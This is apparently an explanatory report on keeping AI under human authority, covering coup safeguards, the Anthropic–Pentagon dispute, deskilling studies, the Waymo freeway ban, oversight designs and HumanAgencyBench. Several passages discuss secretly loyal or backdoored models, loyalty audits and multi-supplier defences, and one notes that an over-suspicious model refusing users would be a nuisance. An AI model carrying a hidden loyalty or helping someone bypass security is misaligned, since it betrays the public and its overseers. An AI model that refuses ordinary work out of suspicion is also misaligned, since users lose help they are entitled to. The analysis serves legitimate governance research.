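In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) reported that the ruling still stood in mid-November. While the ruling stands, suppliers have less reason to resist a government that wants fewer limits. This matters for preventing coups because Forethought recommends that AI companies include rules against helping with coups in their government contracts.

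### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The government exercised its own veto over AI models a few months after objecting to a supplier's veto. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework", under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July.

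The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Such a rule can also cut off Americans if the company cannot reliably tell which users are foreign. Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentator who had predicted that the voluntary programme would become compulsory preapproval took the two cases as proof.

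The critics objected to a decision that came after the release and followed no clear rules. Few of them objected to a government stopping a dangerous release, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that Anthropic itself had argued for such a power. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, officials reportedly finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Conner points out that outsiders therefore do not know which models it covers or who may see it.

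A secret standard gives officials more power than a published one would, even if they use it honestly. A developer that does not know the standard has reason to stay on good terms with the officials who set it. Anthropic was in court against the same government at the time, which made it hard for outsiders to tell a security decision from a reprisal. The security fears may have been well founded, but if the government had published its criteria beforehand, the company and the public could have checked the decision against them.

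### Rules for what a model will refuse

Developers describe how they want their models to behave in documents called model specifications or constitutions. Forethought recommends that these documents require AI to follow the law, and require systems that do AI research to refuse to help anyone bypass security or build a secret loyalty into a model. A model that obeyed such rules could provide some of the resistance that reluctant soldiers and engineers provide now.

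*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised OpenAI's specification around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and a user's instructions are ordinarily the best evidence of what the user wants. OpenAI sets firm boundaries around this and expects models to use judgment where instructions don't cover a situation.

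Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution, which the D.C. Circuit described as containing principles such as weighing helpfulness against avoiding harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic also asks Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic itself.

Both approaches leave a lot to the model's judgment, which has advantages over a list of banned requests. A coup leader would be unlikely to state his aim and might instead ask for a legal memo, a new rota for the guards and a change to a computer's permissions, none of which would appear on such a list. But judgment is harder to test than a list, and a model that often suspected its users of plotting would be a nuisance and would have some power of its own over what they could do.

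A contract for "all lawful uses" might leave this protection in place, because a coup is rarely lawful. But the supplier would lose the right to object to lawful but dangerous uses. The contract would also leave open who decides what the law permits while the president and the courts disagree, which is when a refusal would matter most.

The bigger weakness of rules against helping with a coup is that the developer can make another version of the model without them. Forethought notes that employees often have access to "helpful-only" models, which have few restrictions, and Anthropic offered the military a version with looser terms than the commercial one. The rules therefore constrain customers much more than they constrain the people who run the training. An executive could publish a good specification and train a private model on a different one. Forethought recommends that several independent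 groups test whether models follow their specifications, but this would help only if the groups could also test the internal models.

### Audits, shared access and several suppliers

Loyalty audits are meant to deal with such private changes. Auditors would examine the model and its training data and code for signs that it secretly served someone. To catch a loyalty that passes from one generation of models to the next, they would have to start with the systems the developer uses for its own research, well before an army or ministry considered buying anything. Forethought adds that a company's security should hold against its own senior executives, which is an unusual demand because security staff normally answer to them.

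Sharing access to advanced models would make exclusive access less likely and give auditors better tools. Anthropic did something like this with its Mythos model in April 2026. According to the Northern District of California, it briefed senior officials before releasing the model outside the company, deployed it for defensive cybersecurity work, and later extended access to government partners. This widened access without opening the model to everyone. But Anthropic chose who received access, and access that a company can withdraw gives less protection against that company than access guaranteed by law or contract.

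Shared access helps only if those who have it are independent of one another. If a company shared its best model with a single government agency, the two could monitor each other, but they could also cooperate against everyone else. Also giving access to a legislature, a court's technical staff or a rival developer would make such cooperation harder, but it would increase the risk of theft, so the most dangerous abilities are the hardest to share.

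Forethought also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 10% chance of delivering a secretly loyal system. A government that buys from one of them runs a 10% risk that its whole army is compromised. If it buys from all three, and the chances are independent, that risk falls to 0.1%, but the risk that at least part of the army is compromised rises to 27%.

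Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the rest of the army would do. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when nobody intervened. Using several suppliers therefore protects a country best if the loyal systems can recognise a coup and are allowed to resist it. The suppliers should also not all build on the same underlying model, because their systems might then share the same loyalty.

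Having several suppliers makes each less powerful, but it also makes each one's refusal less effective, as the Pentagon dispute showed. A government worried about secretive AI companies will want many suppliers, but citizens worried about their government may be better protected by having few, or by a law that imposes the same limits on all of them. Legislation is the better answer because it would protect the public without relying on individual companies to refuse.

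### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Some companies have tried to build checks into their own ownership. Fortune described Anthropic's arrangements in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026), after the company filed to sell shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Its trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly, so they have less to gain than an ordinary shareholder from putting profit first. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

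In the terms of Moon and Boudreaux's coalition model, that share makes its holder a decisive coalition of one on any question that a simple majority settles. The other shareholders together have 49.9% and can neither pass nor block such a measure without it. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing control of the vote. Their control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, so as few as three people could exercise it.

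This protects the company from investors who want it to take more risks for profit. It has to rely mainly on the trust for protection from the founders. If a chief executive wanted an internal model that obeyed only him, the directors could dismiss him, as boards usually can, and the trust could replace directors who would not act. He would therefore need the silence of several people whom the founders had not appointed, which is a real obstacle.

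But the trustees and directors would first have to find out about it. They have formal authority over the company's leadership, but they depend on the company for most of what they know about its models, just as Aghion and Tirole's principal depends on her agent. An outside auditor who reported directly to the trust would strengthen it considerably. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended, so its strength also depends on who can amend it and how easily. No corporate structure could have stopped the Commerce Department in June, or protected the company if Hegseth had carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act.

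### Who controls the safeguards?

Each of these safeguards gives somebody power. An auditor can delay a rival's product, a licensing office can favour its friends, and the people who write a model specification decide what millions of users may do. The events of June show that this is a practical concern. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, published a few days before the withdrawal, already described the executive order as part of a style of government that relies on broad executive discretion. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* likewise describes a series of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

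Without safeguards, the companies that build AI would keep the power to decide how it behaves. But safeguards can do more harm than good if they move that power to one official. It is safer to give the people who run safeguards as little power as the job requires. An office that can only block a model cannot use the model to seize power. It could still help a favoured company by blocking that company's competitors, so it should have to apply published criteria to every company and give reasons that a court can review. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any scheme for licensing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, should include free-speech protections.

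Dividing the power also helps. Suppose each auditor has a 10% chance of having been corrupted. If one auditor decides whether a model passes, the decision has the same 10% chance of being corrupt. If three independent auditors decide by majority vote, the chance that at least two are corrupt is only 2.8%. The improvement disappears if one minister appoints all three, and it would shrink if they all relied on the same AI model for their analysis.

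Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many of these arrangements on the way to seizing power, but argues that one person alone cannot remove some of them, and that others might prevent the opportunity that first tempts someone to try. Events in the weeks after Hegseth's order partly support this argument. The government could break with Anthropic in a day, but it then had to defend itself in two courts and lost in one.

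Forethought also argues that leaders have a selfish reason to accept limits now, while none of them knows who will end up with the most powerful AI. A chief executive who might lose out in someone else's coup should want rules that prevent any coup. This reason is strongest when several companies and governments have similarly powerful AI, because a leader who was far ahead would have much less to fear from the others.

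## Why authority can be hard to take back

When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, it gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products. A department that needs six months to leave a supplier has lost some control in the meantime, but not permanently. The seriousness of a loss of authority depends on both how much influence people have now and how likely they are to regain what they have lost.

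*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses *H*, for human agency, to mean the level of effective human influence at a given time, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). *Q* is the probability that people avoid losing that influence permanently, either by keeping it or by restoring it. The probability of permanent loss is therefore 1 − *Q*. Nobody has worked out how to measure *H* or *Q*, but the distinction between them is useful without numbers.

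Suppose a ministry hands all its benefit decisions to software for a year but pays the staff who used to make them to stay in practice. Its *H* is low and its *Q* is high. In a second ministry, officials overrule the software every day, but the last of them will retire in five years and nobody is training to replace them. The second ministry has more influence now but is less likely to keep it.

People can lose control of something for a long time and still recover it. Suppose they have a 5% chance of recovering it in the first year. If the chance stays at 5% every year, they have a 36% chance of still being without control after 20 years, but they are almost certain to recover it eventually. If the chance instead halves each year, they have about a 90% chance of never recovering it. The two cases look identical in the first year, so telling them apart requires knowing whether recovery is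 getting harder.

RAND's Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave the end state in his model. They may no longer have the skills, the systems may be too costly and complex to remove, and whoever is in control would have to agree to the change. Each of these can also trap a single organisation long before anything like that end state is reached.

### Doctors who used AI and then worked without it

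The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from four Polish clinics. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, and had it on for some days and off for others. The study compared only examinations done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

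A fall this large would rarely happen by chance alone (p = 0.009), but AI may not have been the only cause. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors or different patients could explain part of the fall. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long each doctor spent looking.

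With the software switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This is also puzzling, because they had found more unaided a few months earlier, and in randomised trials such software had raised detection by about eight percentage points. The data fit two explanations. The doctors may have become so much worse that the software could not make up for it, or something else may have changed, such as the mix of patients. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the first, and suggest that earlier trials overstated the software's benefit because the unaided doctors in them had already become less skilled.

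Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible, in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill.

The Polish study cannot show a lasting loss, because the doctors were still using the software on other days. They may have got used to waiting for it to highlight something, a habit that could disappear once the software was gone.

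In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested this by following 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp at least 5 mm across was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%, which was not significantly different from the starting rate. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may be temporary.

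That is plausible, but the result for experienced doctors offers only limited reassurance. The software never improved their detection rate, so they may not have come to rely on it. The margin of error is also wide enough to include a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. A better test would use the same three phases with doctors who had come to depend on the software.

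### Programmers learning with AI

Taking back a task may also require newcomers who can learn it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Tamkin also worked on the farming trial. A randomly chosen half of the programmers had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

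The group with the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary, and the assistant did not make people significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned to find faults because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. They typically met three errors, compared with one for the group with AI. People need the same skill to check code an AI has written.

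Because the researchers assigned the assistant at random, the trial is good evidence that the assistant caused the lower scores. It provides little evidence about lasting loss, since the whole session took about an hour and the quiz came immediately afterwards. The programmers also failed to gain a new skill rather than losing one they had, and another afternoon of practice might have closed the gap.

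The effect seems to depend on how people use the assistant. Those who asked it to explain things averaged 65% or more on the quiz, while those who left it to write or repair the code averaged under 40%. But each group had between two and seven people, and they chose their own approach, so the better learners may have asked better questions. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who requested AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, but they had also chosen whether to request it.

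Randomised trials give clearer evidence. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with about 1,000 high-school students, whose scores on maths practice problems rose by 48% with a basic GPT-4 tutor. In a later exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had the tutor. In another trial, an AI assessed and guided 968 people practising empathic communication but left them to do the work themselves, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation on most measures.

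### When a lost skill reduces agency

People often give up skills without losing agency. Few city dwellers can grow their own food, and the time this saves lets them do things a subsistence farmer could not. If software finds more cancers than doctors ever did, patients are better off even when doctors get worse at finding them unaided.

Losing a skill matters when people need it to notice the system's mistakes or to manage without the system. Doctors who can no longer recognise adenomas cannot tell when an update has made the software miss them. A hospital with only such doctors will also struggle to refuse if the supplier triples its price. The loss would do much less harm if a nearby hospital still had doctors who worked unaided and could check a sample of the results.

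An organization can rebuild a skill if a few people have kept it, but rebuilding is much harder if no one has. Suppose a bank needs 100 credit analysts, each analyst can train two newcomers a year, and newcomers can train others after their first year. The number of analysts then triples each year. A bank that kept ten analysts would have 100 in a little over two years, and a bank that kept one would need a little over four. A bank that kept none would have to hire from outside, which works only if other banks kept theirs.

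### Systems that are costly to remove

An organisation with the skills to take back authority from an AI system may still find it too disruptive, because important work would stop in the meantime. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that the system may also run in many places at once or feed its results to other software. Switching off one copy might then change very little, and it would not undo decisions that people had already acted on.

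These costs tend to grow. Suppose a bank's lending software makes bad decisions that cost £2 million a year. If the directors plan five years ahead, they should be willing to pay up to £10 million to remove it. Removal costs £4 million in the first year, but the cost rises by £2 million each year as the bank connects more of its work to the software. If the directors put off the decision until the fifth year, removal costs £12 million. They then keep software that they would have removed earlier, even though they never decided to make it permanent.

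### Needing consent from whoever is in control

Money and training do not help if the party in control can refuse to give it up. Boudreaux is writing about AI systems, but people can refuse too. A supplier can withhold the records a customer needs to leave, and officials can keep running a scheme that suits them, as they did with Robodebt until court cases forced a change.

Robodebt also shows that the consent of whoever holds authority matters less when an outsider can force the holder to act. But even a court order achieves little if the operator cannot comply without halting an essential service.

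The obstacles also reinforce one another. A supplier has reason to agree to its customers' terms if they can leave within a week, but it can refuse at little risk if they have dismissed their experts and would need two years to leave.

### California's bar on Waymo's freeway driving

Authorities can sometimes withdraw an AI system's permission quickly. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Earlier corrective measures had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones. Waymo said nobody was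 hurt on Highway 101 and there were no collisions.

California's DMV did not need Waymo's agreement to ban it from freeways, because Waymo needs a permit to operate. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that officials added the restriction to that permit. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that they also added it to the company's permit for driverless testing, so Waymo could not continue its freeway trips by calling them tests. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* says the ban will last until the company corrects the problems. Sataua reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that Waymo also paused freeway driving in other states, where the order did not apply.

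Waymo's freeway driving was easier to pause because the task was narrow. The company had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), so officials could stop those rides without changing the rest of the service.

Passengers had an alternative too, since almost any human driver can use a freeway. If a future generation grows up without learning to drive, the same order could leave many people stranded, and officials might hesitate to issue it. The failures were also easy to see, unlike a wrongly refused loan, and a video of the incident on Highway 280 spread widely online.

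Even a quick withdrawal of authority can cause harm. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. If the same gap held on freeways, every million miles that passengers switched to human drivers would lead to about 2.8 more crashes. Barring Waymo from freeways may still have been right, because a good average record does not show that a car is safe around road workers. But a regulator that ignores the harm a system prevents will sometimes make people less safe by taking back control.

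### Finance, administration and defence

Bank regulators often have legal powers comparable to those of California's motor vehicle department, but finance might lack a human fallback. If most lenders had dismissed their analysts and rented the same scoring software, a regulator that barred it would stop most lending. The software's task is also broader, because a single score may determine the interest rate and credit limit as well as the approval. Humans cannot replace software that trades in milliseconds, although an exchange can suspend trading for a time.

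In public administration the regulator is the weak point, because a government would have to restrain itself. Courts and auditors can step in, but they usually depend on someone bringing a case or keeping records. An agency also cannot suspend benefit payments the way Waymo suspended freeway rides. It needs staff who can take over the same week, but automation saves money largely because the agency doesn't employ them.

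Defence could lack all the conditions that helped in California. Secrecy hides failures from the public, and few outside bodies can order an army to stop using a weapon. Human soldiers and analysts may be too slow to replace a system that reacts in seconds, and an army that gives up such a system may be at a disadvantage against an enemy that keeps one. The Pentagon could order Claude's removal because it was the customer and had another supplier. But it was replacing one company's AI with another's, which is much easier than giving the work back to people.

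### Testing whether people can take over

An organisation can find out how easily it could take work back from an AI system by running without it for a set period and measuring the delays, the errors and the number of staff needed. A bank might switch off its lending software for a month in randomly chosen branches and compare them with branches that kept it.

Suppose a bank's ten loan officers can decide 1,000 applications a week with software but only 400 without it. If the bank stopped using the software, its backlog would grow by 600 applications a week, and it would need 25 officers to keep up. If hiring and training another 15 takes a year, the bank needs about a year to take back its lending decisions, even if its contract lets it drop the software sooner.

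Errors take more work to measure. Independent reviewers should judge a sample of files from both sets of branches, so that the comparison includes the software's own mistakes, and they should not know which branches had the software. The sample also has to be large, because with 200 files from each set, a rise in errors from 5% to 8% could easily be chance. With 1,000 from each, the same rise would be fairly convincing.

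The bank would also have to make sure that staff worked without AI. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot despite stricter warnings. The researchers had to watch screen recordings to check that people complied. Ordinary output would not reveal the problem. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, points out that two people can produce the same work with AI but differ in what they have learned. Contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person help to tell them apart.

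Some systems are too important to switch off for a test. A hospital could instead have doctors record their own findings before they see the software's, and act on both. This protects patients and measures errors, but it does not show what would happen to waiting times if the software were switched off.

A single test shows only the bank's current position. If it needs 25 officers this year, 40 next year and 70 the year after, its chance of recovery is shrinking even if customers notice no change. Regular tests would also slow the decline, because staff would get some practice.

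Passing the test does not settle the question of consent, because a supplier that cooperates with a one-month trial might still resist a customer who wants to leave for good. One bank's result may also be too optimistic, because that bank could hire analysts from its competitors. If a fault disabled software that all the banks used, they would all be trying to hire the same analysts at once.

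## Safeguards that aim to keep people deciding

An organisation whose people keep making decisions has less authority to win back from AI later. One simple way to try this is to have a loan officer record her own decision on an application before the software shows its recommendation. In the farming trial, the AI agent usually gave its view first, and the analysts mostly adopted it.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) sets out a procedure in which the screen hides the AI's answer until the accountant has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100 per cent. An auditor can then see how often she changed her mind. The paper does not test whether this reduces harmful reliance on the AI or just makes people stick to a mistaken first answer.

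Experiments on similar designs suggest that an early commitment gives only partial protection. Of the farming analysts who had taken a position, 60% dropped it when the agent disagreed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates alone and then with AI. On average, their final estimates were about halfway between their original ones and the software's. They moved towards the AI's estimate whether or not it was better than theirs, and its influence seemed stronger under time pressure. Moving halfway is sensible if the expert and the software are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes, because averaging cancels some of the error.

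*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors do better using AI before or after giving their own answers. Seventy American doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some could use the AI from the start, while others first gave their own answers using ordinary reference works. The AI-first group scored 85% and the AI-second group scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group did better by about nine points. Both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored without AI.

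The trial also revealed a flaw in the procedure. Doctors who went first pasted their answers into the AI, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time if it had seen them, and 3% of the time if it had not. The AI was partly repeating the doctor's opinion, so a hospital that wants two independent opinions has to keep the doctor and the AI from seeing each other's answers until both have given their own.

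### Combining separate judgments

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure that aims to keep people deciding. A person and an AI system judge a case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without the AI's advice, and breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues tested this method on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human judgments on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and whether an offender would be rearrested. It was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing one person the AI's advice. It was more accurate in every dataset, though by only 0.2 points in one.

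Most of the gain came from cases where the first person was wrong and the AI was right. People who saw the AI's advice adopted it in only 34% of those cases, whereas the tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71%. Unlike the farming analysts, the people who saw the advice followed the AI too little, perhaps because they had already given an answer and received only a verdict instead of a conversation. When the AI was wrong, the tie-breaker procedure did worse than showing people the advice. People who saw mistaken advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, but tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, because people and software tended to get the same cases wrong. The AI was right often enough (77% of the time) for the gains to outweigh the losses.

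In the coalition model, this procedure gives the AI one vote out of three. The AI can settle a case only by agreeing with one of the two people, and they can outvote it if they agree with each other. The organisation openly gives the AI some authority in exchange for removing its influence over how people think about the case.

This approach requires more human work. The tie-breaker was needed for about a third of cases on average, and for nearly half in one set. A bank that reviews 105 files a day, at 20 minutes each, would need five officers for the first judgments and nearly two more for the ties. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the best experts for the ties. They used judgments that people had already made for other studies, whereas staff who know that a colleague will settle any disagreement might take less care.

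### Arguments for every option

The agent in the farming trial argued mainly for one side. A designer could instead require such an agent to make the best case for each option. Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes a similar approach, in which the software offers evidence for and against whichever options the person wants to examine and need not recommend any.

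Experiments have had mixed results on whether evaluative AI helps. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared it with ordinary recommendations. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports that people in that study who used evaluative AI to sort houses into three price bands made better decisions and took no longer. Kornowicz's own experiment found no significant improvement. Participants estimated how likely a person was to earn more than the median income, using 20 facts about that person, and had to press a button to see the arguments on each side. They engaged with the arguments only superficially. The house-price experiment showed some evidence automatically, which may explain part of the difference. If so, a busy loan officer will get little benefit from a tool that shows the arguments against a decision only at the press of a button.

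Both tasks had right answers, so neither experiment shows what would happen with a choice like the farming analysts', where every option is defensible and deference was strongest.

A second adviser can also offer people an opposing view. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), second opinions made people less likely to accept the AI's mistakes but more likely to reject its good advice. Whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI model made no detectable difference.

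Designers can also interrupt people to make them think before they accept an AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and Malaya (2021) tested three such interruptions with 199 people and found that they reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations. The interruptions worked better for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably needed them less. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another experiment, with 373 participants, in which AI recommendations biased judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence and three interruptions failed to reduce that bias.

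In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing and the resulting draft. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and others had to say what would happen if a step changed. The question about assumptions led to less overreliance than the what-if question, but neither differed significantly from asking nothing. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, although those who got it accepted more faulty work than any other group. A company that chose the safeguard its staff preferred could therefore pick the less effective one.

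### Support for the people who oversee agents

These designs help with one decision at a time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are more concerned with what happens to someone who supervises an AI agent for months. They argue that the work wears down the attention and skill it requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They add that a tired reviewer's approvals may go back to the developer as evidence of success. Training on those approvals would then favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, making the next reviewer's job harder.

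Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both developers and the organisations that use agents. Developers can group related actions so that a reviewer judges them together, and can ask her at important moments what evidence would change her mind. Organisations can schedule breaks, move people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They can also stop rewarding output alone, and bar anyone who gains from an approval from granting it. The researchers point out that breaks and the separation of roles keep working even after a reviewer's judgment has started to slip, while probing questions do not.

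They also recommend planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them, as Anthropic did once with a dangerous command. If an employer plants one error a day for 20 working days, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors will find about 16, and one who catches 14%, roughly the rate in Anthropic's test, will find about three. A month is enough to tell the two apart. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot only the planted ones. The employer must also make sure that a missed planted error does no damage.

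Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer might use the results to judge performance. A reviewer who knows that her boss counts overrides can also make enough of them to look diligent without thinking any harder.

Their paper argues for these measures without testing them. It answers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by noting that a search engine only returns pages for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent acts and asks for permission along the way. This difference is real, but it does not show that people cannot adapt. Some of the evidence for lasting harm, such as workers' own reports and an early study of brain activity during essay writing, is also thin. The case for planting errors is stronger, because an employer that does so learns whether its reviewers catch them.

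*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI systems ran 280 complete social-science research projects. One design required the systems to stop for a human decision at three points. It also used ordinary, predictable code instead of language models to handle data and do the statistical estimation. Critical failures fell from 72% of runs to 16% under this design. Because it combined both changes, the human decisions may have contributed a lot or very little to the drop.

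### How HumanAgencyBench scores assistants

Regulators and buyers would find it easier to demand better designs if they could measure them. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, built a test of how far AI assistants support their users' agency. It covers six behaviours and has 500 simulated user messages for each. The average scores of 25 models released up to 2025 were low to moderate:

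| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Avoiding manipulation of the user's values | 42% |
| Correcting misinformation | 40% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39% |
| Encouraging learning | 34% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 33% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24% |

A language model wrote 3,000 candidate messages for each behaviour and graded them for quality. Software then picked 500 varied messages from the best 2,000. A second language model scores the assistant's reply to each message, starting from ten points and deducting for faults. In one test, a statistics student asks for help working out why a measure of fit keeps falling, but doesn't want to be told the answer. An assistant that explains it outright loses seven points for giving the solution, five for leaving the student nothing to do, four for asking no guiding questions and two for not preparing her for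 similar problems. The deductions total 18 points, more than the ten it started with, so it scores zero.

To check the marking, the researchers had 468 people grade 900 of the replies. The marking model's grades agreed with the average human grade better than individual people's grades agreed with one another. The model is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a panel of the public, though the panel's members often disagreed about what supports agency.

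Scores did not rise steadily as models improved. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on maintaining social boundaries, for example by declining to act as a user's partner, but the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13%. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. In the tests for value manipulation, the user has an odd priority, such as a fondness for palindromes, and the assistant loses points for steering her towards money or another conventional benefit. All of these models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

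Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. An assistant could get full marks on the test of important decisions by declining to help the people who most need advice. The test penalises an assistant for telling a user whether to quit her job, because one short exchange is a poor basis for that choice, but someone with nobody else to ask may be better off with a frank recommendation.

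Each test is also a single message and reply. Oberman's adviser builds reliance a little at a time over dozens of exchanges, each of which could look harmless to a marker. The benchmark cannot detect that an assistant gives a million users the same advice, or that a bank has told its officers to accept whatever the assistant recommends. It measures only how the assistant behaves, so researchers would have to follow people over time to learn what happens to their agency.

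### Audits of institutions and the seat that always defers

Moon and Boudreaux want researchers to test institutions as well. Their proposed agency evaluations would measure whether an AI system reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions, influences outcomes, or shapes which alternatives reach the people who decide. Organisations would repeat the measurements over the years and check whether people could take the work back from the AI system. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology could add the make-up of coalitions to the AI risks it helps organisations measure.

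They also suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. For instance, a law might require every coalition able to approve a military strike to include at least one person, so that no group of AI systems could order a strike by itself.

The requirement gives that person a veto but doesn't ensure that she uses it. Suppose an AI system recommends 100 strikes, ten of them mistaken, and a commander who studied every recommendation would recognise and stop eight of the ten. If she accepts 90% of the recommendations without study, she will stop fewer than one mistaken strike on average, and if she accepts all of them that way, she will stop none. The coalitions are the same in all three cases, so an audit that counted seats would find full compliance each time. Adding four more commanders who always accept would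 add four signatures without stopping any more mistaken strikes.

An auditor can tell these commanders apart by planting mistaken recommendations in an exercise. Where no answer is plainly mistaken, the auditor could flip a coin to decide which option the AI recommends, as in the farming trial. If the commander's choices follow the coin, the AI effectively holds the seat. A participation rule would be much stronger if it counted a seat only when its holder had recently passed such a test.

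The rule must also leave the holder enough time, so if it sets a minimum number of people, it should also set a maximum number of decisions for each. Tomašev and colleagues draw on "span of control", a term from the study of organisations for the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They argue that designers need to find out how many AI agents one expert can oversee with an acceptably low error rate, and that the number will depend on the task.

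### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if a contract requires them, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person express their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

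The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a bank could have an officer sign every refusal and claim that a human had decided. European data protection authorities have tried to close it with guidance that the human's involvement must be meaningful and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result.

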